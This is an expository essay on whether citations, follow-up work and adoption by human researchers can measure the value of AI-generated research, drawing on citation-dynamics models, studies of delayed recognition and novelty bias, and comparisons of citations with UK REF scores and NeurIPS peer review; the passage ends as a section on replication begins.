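# Downstream human uptake as a measure of the value of AI-generated research

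## What uptake means and what it is meant to show

Downstream uptake is what other people do with a research result after its release, such as citing it, building on it or putting it to use. Universities and funders have long used citation counts, the most visible measure of uptake, as a rough guide to which papers matter. One proposal is to apply the same test to AI-generated results, meaning results whose main content an AI system produced, even if people chose the problem or checked the answer. AI systems now produce proofs, algorithms, papers and candidate materials faster than experts can judge them, and the hope is that uptake will show which ones are important. The main alternatives are benchmark scores (the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes) and expert panels (specialists who judge a result directly).

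The difficulty is clearest in mathematics, because computers can often check whether a result is correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in one day, with complete machine-checkable proofs for 42%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had already described a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can verify them, then faster than anyone can write them up readably, and finally faster than the community can work them into definitive form. When proofs were scarce, the existence of a proof was some evidence that the theorem was worth proving, since a person had thought it worth months of work. A proof is much weaker evidence of this when it comes from a system that attempts thousands of problems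 and spends a few hours of computing on each.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker is a program that checks each inference in a formally written proof. Lean is the checker used for OpenAI's certificates. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's manual, the *Lean Language Reference*, describes increasingly strict checks. One command lists the axioms on which a theorem depends, which reveals any gap filled with a placeholder. A stricter tool, comparator, rebuilds the proof in an isolated environment and checks that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement.

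A person still has to get that trusted copy right, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks and their offshoots that mechanically confirmed 398 faults, including vacuous theorems and unsound axioms. So someone who knows the subject must check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. After that, little doubt about correctness remains. But the kernel applies the same test to a deep theorem and a school exercise, so passing it doesn't show how deep a result is.

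*After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), describes the gap using two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, connect with what they know and use for further progress. A Lean formalization fully meets the logical standard but may give mathematicians no such ideas.

### Correct, new, non-routine, significant

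It helps to ask separately whether a result is correct, whether it is new, whether it is more than a routine exercise, and whether it matters to others.

Suppose an AI system outputs three theorems, all with valid proofs. The first is that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*². This theorem is thousands of years old, so it is a known result, meaning one that is presented as new although it is already in the literature or follows from it at once. The second theorem bounds the solutions of one particular equation with arbitrary coefficients. The bound is new but routine, because any graduate student could derive it in an afternoon with the textbook method. The third theorem gives the exact number of ways to tile one lopsided 31-sided figure. Its proof is ingenious, but the argument works for no other figure, and nobody has any use for the result. If the argument had worked for every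 figure, people who study tilings could have proved things that were previously out of their reach, and the theorem would have had significance. Significance is how much a result changes what others can prove, explain or do.

The work of Niels Abel and Évariste Galois illustrates the same point about correctness and significance. Abel proved that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree, and Galois built a framework that explains which equations can be solved in radicals. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

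The four questions are not strictly ordered, since an argument with gaps can contain a major idea. De Toffoli and Duede recall William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces. Critics complained that great insight with incomplete proofs could block a field instead of opening it. Newness also comes in degrees. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of devices in OpenAI's October proofs, uses the grade "new combination" for established ingredients in an apparently new arrangement.

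Software can partly assess novelty and routineness. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a pipeline that searches for a theorem in Mathlib (Lean's main library) and in two indexes of published mathematics, which hold 9.2 million and 8.07 million statements. It also runs six of Lean's automatic proof tactics on the theorem for 10 to 30 seconds each, and counts the theorem as trivial if any of them succeeds. Porto acknowledges that the same theorem can pass or fail the triviality test depending on its formal phrasing, and that the older results authors unknowingly duplicate tend to predate the preprint era and be missing from the indexes. Still, a machine can run these checks on the day a result appears. Nobody has an equivalent for significance, because significance depends on what other people can go on to do.

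### Three signals and what they cost

Observers can see uptake in citations, follow-up work and adoption. A citation requires the least commitment, since it adds only a line to a bibliography. Follow-up work is later research that needs the result or its method, rather than just mentioning it. A fair test is whether the later paper would fail without the earlier one. Such work requires more commitment because it takes weeks or years of somebody's career. Adoption means putting a result to practical use, for example by merging code, running an algorithm in production or testing a predicted material. It usually requires the most commitment, since the adopter risks money, equipment or a working system. This order is only a tendency, since merging a ten-line patch may take an hour.

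A signal that takes effort to send screens out casual approval. Let *V* be what a person would gain if a result proved useful, *p* the person's estimate of the chance that it will, and *c* what the person gives up to send the signal. Someone who weighs these sends the signal only if *pV* > *c*, that is, if *p* > *c*/*V*. For a citation, *c* is close to zero, so almost any *p* will do and an observer learns little. For a year of follow-up work, *c* is large, so the observer learns that the person put *p* above a high threshold.

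Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a batch of results are significant. Suppose also that 90% of the significant results and 60% of the others are cited, while 40% of the significant results and 2% of the others attract follow-up work. A cited result then has a 7% chance of being significant, barely above the original 5%. A result with follow-up work has a 51% chance, so follow-up work is a good way to identify significant results. Its absence is rather poor evidence that a result is insignificant, because a result without follow-up work still has a 3% chance of being significant, compared with about 1% for an uncited result.

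Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, offers an extreme example of references that take no effort to make. Porto reports a network analysis by Li and colleagues of 308,129 declarations in the library. The second most used item, with 69,580 references, is the fact that a thing equals itself. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a standard result in number theory, is not in the top hundred. These references are not citations between papers, but a raw count of either can reflect how unavoidable something is without measuring how much it contributes.

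The threshold *c*/*V* rises when a result is hard to absorb, whatever its merits. The mathematician Henry Cohn, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), describes AI proofs as often cryptic, ad hoc and full of needless calculation, even when they contain new and important ideas. Cohn adds that the community gives less credit for following up or polishing a discovery than for making it, so *V* is lower too. A significant proof may therefore get no uptake if it is badly written. Uptake measures something like a result's significance minus the effort of understanding it, and that effort may be large for AI-generated results.

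### The argument for uptake

The case for reading significance off uptake rests on four premises:

1. Experts spend scarce effort where they expect a return.
2. Their choices are independent of whoever produced the result.
3. Observers can see those choices soon enough for the answer to be of use.
4. Publicity and reward do not distort the choices.

If all four hold, a stranger's decision to spend a year on a result is about as honest a judgment of its value as one could hope for, because nobody asked for the judgment and the stranger loses time if it is wrong.

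The premise about effort is old. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argued that the scientific community works on economic principles similar to those that regulate the production of goods. In a passage that the blog post *the republic of science* (2016) excerpts, the scientist picks a problem neither too hard nor too easy, so as to get the most from a "limited stock" of intellectual and material resources. This seems right, but proof abundance strains it. Once results far outnumber readers, most will get no attention, whether they are good or bad, so neglect will no longer reflect a judgment of their quality.

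Uptake is not independent when the producer follows up its own work. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the release's paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Those citations provide no outside judgement. How much the timing of uptake matters depends largely on who wants the answer. A funder looking back over a decade can wait for uptake, but an editor may have to decide this month which of a hundred machine proofs to send to referees.

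The worry about distortion is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems gain by raising it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) quotes Tao's warning that generative AI in mathematics is particularly vulnerable to the law, partly because of AI companies' financial incentives. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, advises readers to separate the theorem, its proof and its provenance from the publicity before assessing a company's announcement. This is sound advice, but a citation count also includes citations from readers who don't follow it.

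All four premises are claims about how people behave, so they can be tested against evidence. Citation histories bear on timing. Comparisons with expert judgement and with replication bear on whether effort goes to valuable work. Case histories bear on who follows up the research, and studies of publicity and manipulation bear on distortion.

### Is a solved problem worth anything by itself?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao was not a long-standing opponent of AI. He had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their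 discipline*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object to companies treating such problems as a benchmark, because they see solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

Whoever solved a famous problem, they argue, had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then worked those ideas over in talks, discussions and simplifications until, ideally, a textbook version emerged that a student could follow. Solving the problem was a good proxy for understanding, De Toffoli and Duede explain, because no human could produce an enormously complicated proof without first grasping the ideas that make the theorem true. With AI, a proof no longer shows that anyone has grasped them. Counting solved problems is now subject to something close to Goodhart's law, and counting uptake instead is likely to come under the same pressure.

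The medallists also make the stronger claim that, without willing mathematicians to develop them, ideas that an AI conceives would never become "fully alive". Cohn similarly calls a discovery that the community does not master "just words on a page", and gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture. Even on the generous assumption that the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it, and it has had little of the impact one would hope for. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) goes further, holding that papers produced without human understanding have little mathematical value even if they prove "important" propositions.

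On this stronger view, uptake is part of what makes a result valuable, whereas in the four-premise argument it is only evidence of value. That protects the uptake test from error but makes it rather empty, since a neglected proof could never be a missed discovery. Defining significance by what others *can* do with a result avoids this problem, because a theorem can then matter even if nobody has used it yet.

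Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, takes the rival view in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and argues that discovering what is true can have value whether or not people can understand it. He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, so building on verified machine proofs would give them more tools. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, holds a milder position in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and considers neither temperament wrong.

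Taken strictly, the view that truth is valuable in itself gives no way to rank results, because the textbook bound on an arbitrary equation is exactly as true as a theorem about fluid flow. Nguyen takes the view less strictly, welcoming the truths "that we find useful" and expecting machine proofs to force mathematicians to confront what is worth understanding. So even on Nguyen's view people have to choose among true results, and uptake records some of their choices. The disagreement between Cohn and Nguyen matters for the results that nobody chooses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) raises the possibility of a separate strand of "AI mathematics" that AI systems find interesting but that may be already known or uninteresting to humans. Measured by human uptake, that whole strand would have almost no value. Cohn would probably accept that result, but Nguyen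 would have reason to reject it for any part of the strand that was both true and new.

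## How citations build up over time

Citations are usually the first sign of uptake that an observer can look up, because databases record them automatically. The usefulness of a count depends on its citation window, the period after publication that it covers. Papers gather citations at very different speeds, so a count taken after two years can rank them quite differently from one taken after twenty. The AI-generated proofs that most need judging are only months old, so their citation counts cover only a short window.

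### A formula for citation histories

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a formula for the number of citations *c*(*t*) that a paper has collected by time *t*:

c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

- λ is the paper's fitness, meaning how strongly researchers respond to it compared with other papers.
- μ sets how soon they notice it. The bulk of the citations takes a time of about exp(μ) to arrive.
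- σ sets how fast attention fades. A larger σ spreads the citations over a longer period.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 as the paper ages.
- *m* is the average number of references in a new paper, about 30.

The formula rests on three assumptions: papers differ in fitness, their appeal fades with age, and a paper that already has many citations is more likely to get another. *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2014) expresses these as a rate, dc/dt = λf(t)(m + c), where *f* describes the rise and fall of attention. Without *m*, a paper with no citations could never get its first. Dividing both sides by *m* + *c* and integrating gives ln((m + c)/m) = λΦ, where Φ is the running total of *f*, and this rearranges into the formula.

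As *t* grows, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches *m*(exp(λ) − 1). This limit doesn't depend on μ or σ, so in this model a slow start delays a paper's citations without reducing their eventual number. Wang, Song and Barabási infer a paper's fitness, λ, from its citations and don't try to measure the paper's intrinsic value.

### What a young count can distinguish

Take two papers with μ = 1.5 and σ = 1, with time in years. One has λ = 1 and the other λ = 2. The formula gives these average counts:

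| Age | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 years | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 7 | 16 |
| 5 years | 22 | 59 |
| 10 years | 36 | 115 |
| Eventually | 52 | 192 |

The fitter paper ends up with almost four times as many citations, but at 0.55 years (between six and seven months) the expected gap is about half a citation. Actual counts vary around these averages. If citations arrive as independent random events, the fitter paper is ahead at that point only about 49% of the time, the two are tied 33% of the time, and the weaker paper is ahead 18% of the time. By five years the fitter paper is almost certain to be ahead.

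At two months, 97% of papers as good as the fitter one would have no citations. OpenAI's October 2026 papers were about that old in early December, so on these settings a lack of citations is essentially no evidence about their quality.

In a fast-moving field with μ = 0, the two papers would average 9 and 22 citations at 0.55 years, so an early count would be quite informative. But an observer of a new paper doesn't know μ. While Φ is small, the formula is close to *m*λΦ, so the early count gives only the product of fitness and speed. A paper with λ = 1 that people notice sooner (μ = 1) stays ahead of the λ = 2 paper for about 18 months, but finishes with 52 citations to the other's 192. This makes early counts awkward for judging AI results, because a company announcement can bring in readers on the first day whether the result is deep or not.

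### How well the formula predicts

Wang, Song and Barabási fitted the formula to the first five years of citations to *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s. Twenty-five years later, 93.5% of the papers had citation totals within the predicted range, but Physics Today's *Model predicts future citation rate for recently published journal articles* notes that many of the ranges were wide. It also describes the 6.5% that the model missed as papers that started slowly and became significant more than five years after publication, which makes them the most important papers for an early test to find.

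They also compared papers from three journals of very different standing, *Physical Review B*, *PNAS* and *Cell*. Papers with equal citation counts at year two diverged over the following years, whereas papers with λ near 1 converged on similar totals by year 20. The convergence is partly built in, since λ is derived from the citation record. The divergence does not have this problem and is direct evidence against relying on two-year counts.

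Jian Wang (not the Dashun Wang who devised the model) and two colleagues repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (Wang, Mei and Hicks 2014). The fit gave 14.75% of papers unreasonably large values, with μ above 5 and λ above 10. With time in years, μ = 5 means that the bulk of a paper's citations take about 148 years to arrive, and λ = 10 means that it eventually receives some 660,000. They also found that the model predicted long-term citations less accurately than short-term counts alone did.

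*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the model's developers, attributes the errors to overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a few data points. It says that standard methods prevent this and that the model beats the simple approach with or without them. Shen and colleagues had already described one such method, which pulls each paper's λ towards values typical of the whole collection. Without it, their model did well on most papers but badly on a handful, because λ sits in an exponent and a small error in it can become a huge error in the forecast. With ten years of data per paper, the method reduced the average error over the next ten years to about 8% for *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s.

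The reply deals with the absurd forecasts, but the remedy is much less useful for new AI results. All of Shen and colleagues' test papers had more than ten citations within five years. For a paper with no citations yet, the uncorrected model estimates λ = 0 and forecasts zero citations forever. The corrected model relies mostly on what is typical of comparable papers, but nobody has decades of citation records for AI-generated proofs. In *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, Guo and Suo (2014) object to how the formula was derived, not to its accuracy, which has to be tested against data anyway.

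An independent test partly supports each side. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years, all with at least ten citations in their first five years. They sorted the papers into four classes by the shape of their citation curves, ignoring the totals. For the class whose citations peaked earliest, which included over a third of the papers, no model did better than assuming that citations would stop after year ten. The formula was the best method for the other three classes.

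The 374 papers in the slowest class received only 7% of their citations in the first two years, when their counts looked much like those of other papers. Yet about 60% of them ended up among the most cited tenth of the sample. Even with ten years of data, the formula's predictions of their 50-year totals were off by about 40% on average. Reia and Fontanari conclude that short-term counts are not useful for evaluation, which seems right for identifying the papers that will eventually be cited most.

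### Early citations attract later ones

The term *m* + *c* in the rate equation means that every citation makes the next one more likely. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), used a game to work out the effects of this feedback. The game starts with 1,000 urns, each holding one red ball and one black ball. The player draws a ball from the first urn. If it is red, the player puts it back with an extra red ball and draws again. If it is black, the player moves on to the next urn. The chance of drawing red starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two, and so on.

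On average, 500 urns finish with no successes and ten finish with 99 or more. The urns were identical at the start, so they differ only because of luck in the early draws. Price called this process cumulative advantage. The game shows only that luck *can* produce a few large successes and many failures. Real papers also differ in quality, so their citation counts reflect both quality and luck.

Under the 2013 formula, the papers with λ = 1 and λ = 2 end with 52 and 192 citations. Without the feedback, they would end with 30 and 60. The feedback also magnifies any head start. If a paper begins with *k* citations, the same formula adds *k*·exp(λ) to its final total, so ten citations on the day of release become 27 for the first paper and 74 for the second. In the model, the effect is the same whether those ten come from impressed strangers, the producer's own follow-up papers or language models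 choosing references.

Reputation has a similar effect. The sociologist Robert Merton used the name "Matthew effect" for the tendency of eminent scientists to get far more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (Merton, 1988) gives the example of two papers by the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, which appeared back to back in one journal and which they regarded as a single joint work. Lewontin was much better known among the population geneticists who read the papers. The paper with Lewontin as first author collected about 525 citations, and the one with Hubby as first author about 310. Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's applied it, so readers may have had more use for the results, but two geneticists who knew the work well attributed the gap to reputation. A well-known AI company's name on a proof could easily have the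 same effect.

### Papers ignored for decades

Bibliometricians call a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then becomes popular a sleeping beauty. Earlier studies picked these out with arbitrary cut-offs, such as a minimum number of years asleep. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cut-offs with a "beauty coefficient" that anyone can compute for any paper. Let *y*(*t*) be the citations a paper receives in its *t*-th year alone, and let *p* be the year in which that number peaks. Draw a straight line from the starting value to the peak:

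L(t) = y(0) + (y(p) − y(0))·t/p

The coefficient adds up how far the paper falls below the line each year, relative to its citations in that year:

B = sum over t from 0 to p of (L(t) − y(t)) / max(1, y(t))

Suppose a paper has no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20. The line rises by two a year, the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and *B* = 90. A paper whose yearly citations grew steadily to the same peak would have *B* = 0, as would a paper that peaked in its first year.

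Ke and colleagues computed *B* for 22 million papers. An extreme case is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data with many variables, which "awoke" in 2002. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics awoke in 1994. The scores range continuously from ordinary papers to sleepers, so Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

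Most neglected papers stay neglected. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) counts 989,205 physics publications with no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, then averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), using a different definition, puts the chance of a late awakening at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no citations after five years. Five years without citations is therefore strong evidence that a paper won't be popular soon, but five months without them is not. Neither directly shows whether the paper is significant.

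The awakening often comes from another discipline. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. One example from mathematics is Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks, citations to which rose sharply four decades later, when network science emerged. Wang, Song and Barabási admit that their formula cannot handle such cases. Nobody could have detected this use earlier by watching mathematicians more closely, because network science did not yet exist.

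### The penalty for novelty

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that early citation counts are biased as well as noisy, because the papers that take longest to be cited are not a random selection. They studied 661,643 research articles from 2001 and measured novelty by the journals in each article's reference list. A pair of journals counts as new if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both. A new pair scores higher when the two journals are usually cited alongside different journals. About 89% of the articles had no new pairs. The top 1% of scorers in each field count as highly novel.

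The outcome of interest is whether an article is among the most cited 1% in its field. The study compares highly novel articles with articles that made no new pairing, allowing for field, number of authors, international collaboration and length of reference list:

| Citation window | Odds for highly novel articles |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 27% lower |
| 2 years | 25% lower |
| 3 years | no clear difference |
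| 4 years | 15% higher |
| 15 years | 57% higher |

A two-year citation window puts highly novel papers at a disadvantage, while a 15-year window favours them. These papers are also riskier, with 15% higher odds of landing in the least cited tenth. Their long-run success came from other fields, where their odds of being in the top 1% by citations were 95% higher. They had no advantage in their own field, even after 15 years.

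Taking journal prestige into account doesn't fix the problem. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) combines early citations with the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its papers from the previous two years receive in a year. But Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel articles appeared in journals whose impact factors were about 17% lower than those of journals publishing comparable articles. Citations to highly novel articles were delayed even when they appeared in leading journals. A proof released on a company's website has no journal impact factor to use.

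The measure of novelty is rather crude, since it would miss a new idea whose author cites only the usual journals. The study also could not measure quality directly. Still, neither low nor high quality would explain why these articles start so badly and do so well later. If the pattern holds for AI-generated results, early citations will tend to favour those that extend familiar work over those that link distant subjects.

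### Fast and slow fields

Citation speed varies between journals and can change over time within one. Wang, Song and Barabási estimated that a typical paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* took about three years to collect the bulk of its citations, with little change between 1996 and 2005. For *Cell*, a biology journal, the time rose from 2.4 years to four. *Cell*'s two-year impact factor fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 over the next decade, while the estimated lifetime total for one of its papers rose from 366 citations to 573. The impact factor alone would have suggested that the journal was in decline.

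Differences of this size have a large effect on early citation counts. With λ = 1 and σ = 1, a paper in a field where papers take 2.4 years to collect the bulk of their citations has about six citations after one year. It has about three if the bulk takes four years to collect, and about 0.6 if it takes eight. All three papers eventually reach 52 citations.

Mathematics papers probably gather citations more slowly than papers in most fields, though the evidence is indirect. Ke and colleagues found that subfields of physics, chemistry and mathematics were prominent among the top 0.1% of papers by beauty coefficient. But they counted each field's share of those papers, so a large field would rank high even if its papers were not unusually slow to gather citations. They also warn that comparing coefficients between disciplines can mislead, because citation habits differ. An AI-generated proof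 is most safely compared with human papers of the same age in the same branch of mathematics, though even this comparison misses uses in other fields, which generally come later.

### Replacement and familiarity

A result can also lose citations because a later result supersedes it. Suppose an AI system proves a bound in January, and two years later another system proves a sharper bound that contains the first as a special case. Authors who need the best bound will cite the second paper. If the first was the λ = 2 paper from the worked example and its citations stop at that point, it ends with about 16 citations instead of 192, less than a third of what the weaker paper in that example collects if nobody improves on it. The first bound may have made the second possible, in which case it was significant despite its low citation count. This will happen more often if AI systems keep improving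 on one another's results within months.

A paper can also lose citations because its ideas have become widely known. Wang, Song and Barabási explain that papers are cited less as they age because later work absorbs their ideas. Once an idea is in the textbooks, people use it without citing its source, just as they use calculus without citing Newton or Leibniz. Sociologists of science call this "obliteration by incorporation". The same could happen to a theorem in a library such as Mathlib, because someone writing a formal proof can call the theorem by name without seeing the original paper.

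Pearson's 1901 paper is probably a case of this as well as a sleeping beauty. Statisticians had been using principal component analysis for decades before 2002, while the paper itself was rarely cited. Part of what looks like delayed recognition may just be a delay in citing the source.

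## How well citations agree with expert judgement and replication

Even after decades, a citation count is useful only if it agrees with other evidence of a paper's quality. Experts have scored many thousands of human-written papers, and laboratories have repeated published experiments on a large scale to see whether the findings hold up. If citations match this evidence poorly for human papers, they are unlikely to do better for AI-generated results, which have shorter records and fewer willing readers.

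### Single papers in the UK assessments

Every few years, panels of academics score research from UK universities in the Research Excellence Framework (REF). They give each output one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour, where four stars means "world-leading". *The Metric Tide* (2015), an analysis by HEFCE, which then funded English universities, compared the 2014 scores with 15 indicators for 149,670 outputs, 78% of the total.

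The analysis used Spearman correlations, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. Across all fields and years, the correlation between citations and stars was only 0.25. It was 0.38 for outputs from 2008 and 0.15 for those from 2013, as one would expect if recent papers had not had time to collect citations.

HEFCE also tested whether citations could be used to identify four-star work. For 2008, it predicted four stars for any output with at least 41 citations. About half of these predictions were right, and they found about half of the four-star outputs. Since 24% of all outputs had four stars, the predictions were right about twice as often as random choices would be. In mathematics, the cut-off found only 21% of the four-star outputs, partly because papers there gather citations slowly and are much less likely to reach 41.

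*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) used provisional quality scores for 87,739 articles from 2014 to 2018 that universities had submitted to the UK's 2021 Research Excellence Framework. It compared each article's citations, on a logarithmic scale, with the average for its field and year. The correlation between these adjusted citations and the quality scores was positive in all 34 fields, ranging from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in chemistry, and 0.35 in mathematics. If both measures followed bell curves, the more cited of two random papers would also be the better rated about 62% of the time in mathematics and about 70% in chemistry, compared with 50% by chance.

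Very high citation counts didn't guarantee top marks either. In every field, at least one of the 25 most cited articles received fewer than four stars. Extending the minimum citation window from two years to five hardly changed the correlations. This is consistent with the evidence that important papers can be slow to attract citations, because the panels were also judging fairly new work and may have overlooked the same papers as everyone else.

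The universities chose which work to submit, and 84% of the articles received three or four stars, so there were few weak papers, which probably lowers the correlations. Other features of the exercise could raise them. Eleven of the panels let assessors consult citation data when they disagreed. Each assessor also had to score about 370 outputs in roughly a year, which left little time for close reading and made it tempting to go by reputation. HEFCE found that a measure of the journal's standing correlated with the stars at 0.34, more strongly than the paper's own citations did. The data can't show whether this is because good journals choose good papers or because the journal's name influenced the panels.

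### Why departments agree better than papers

Earlier studies of UK assessments often reported correlations of about 0.7 between citations and expert ratings, but they compared whole departments, whereas HEFCE compared single papers. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) compares departments in the 2014 exercise. For each university and field, it compares the share of outputs rated four stars with the share of papers among the most cited 10% in their field and year.

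| Field | Single papers from 2008 (HEFCE) | University departments (Traag and Waltman) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.68 | above 0.8 |
| Chemistry | 0.61 | above 0.8 |
| Physics | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Public health | 0.39 | above 0.8 |
| Economics | 0.33 | above 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The two columns use different citation indicators and different types of correlation, so small differences between their values mean little, but the rise from 0.33 to above 0.8 in economics is too large to dismiss for that reason.

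A simple model explains how averaging can do this. Suppose that an expert's score for a paper equals its quality plus an error, and that its citations, suitably scaled, equal the same quality plus an unrelated error. Let *B* be the variance in average quality between departments, *W* the variance in quality among papers within a department, and *E* the variance of each error. If every department submits *n* papers, the correlation between its average score and its average citations is

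r(n) = (B + W/n) / (B + (W + E)/n)

With *B* = 0.1, *W* = 0.3 and *E* = 0.6, the correlation is 0.40 for single papers, 0.68 for departments with ten papers and 0.90 for departments with fifty. It rises because the errors largely cancel out in the average while the real differences between departments remain, but averaging gives no more information about any particular paper.

Averaging doesn't help if all departments have the same average quality, because *B* is then zero and the correlation stays the same however many papers each one submits. It also doesn't remove errors that a whole department shares, such as extra citations for working on a fashionable topic. Either could explain why averaging raises the correlation so little for mathematics, although its correlation for single papers is close to that of economics.

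Some of the high correlations in the literature are caused by department size. When Traag and Waltman compared totals instead of shares, the correlation in mathematics rose from 0.39 to 0.96, because a large department has more four-star papers and more highly cited ones. To show the effect, they generated two unrelated measures and multiplied both by department size, and the products had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8.

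Average citations might therefore eventually help to compare two AI systems that had each produced hundreds of proofs, but they would be much less useful for deciding which proofs in a batch deserve attention. Publicity from a company's announcement could also raise citations to the whole batch, and averaging wouldn't remove that effect.

### Experts also disagree with each other

Expert scores also contain errors, which partly explain any low correlation with citations. Traag and Waltman had to guess how much a second set of REF panels would have differed from the first, because nobody had measured it. Under their more pessimistic guess about the panels' consistency, replacing the physics panel with citations would have changed the results only slightly more than rerunning the panel.

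NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran the experiment for real in 2014. Its programme chairs sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
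| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have disagreed on about 36%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half. That last figure is rather uncertain because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to just over 60%. But when the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues again found that a rerun would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of papers that year, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026).

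The two 2014 committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. If each committee's score is a paper's quality plus an independent error, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with one committee's scores at only √0.55, or about 0.74, rather than 1. Nobody knows whether the REF panels were equally noisy, but if they were, the correlation of 0.35 in mathematics would correspond to about 0.47 with the quality the experts were trying to judge, and chemistry's 0.57 to about 0.77. So citations may be a better guide to quality than the raw correlations suggest, though still not a very good one in mathematics.

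Cortes and Lawrence then looked up the papers' citations seven years after the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), indistinguishable from zero. Their answers to a separate question about whether the work might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which are also easier for later researchers to use.

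Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

This conclusion seems a little strong. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even if the reviewers judge well. But the correlation for rejected papers was also weak, at 0.22. The result also doesn't show who was mistaken when a paper has high scores and few citations. The reviewers may have overrated it, or other researchers may have neglected it. An outside check would help, and experiments can be checked this way because other scientists can repeat them.

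### Findings that failed to replicate

Replication tests whether a finding is correct, not whether it is important. But a false finding is of little use to anyone who builds on it, so a good measure of value should not favour false findings.

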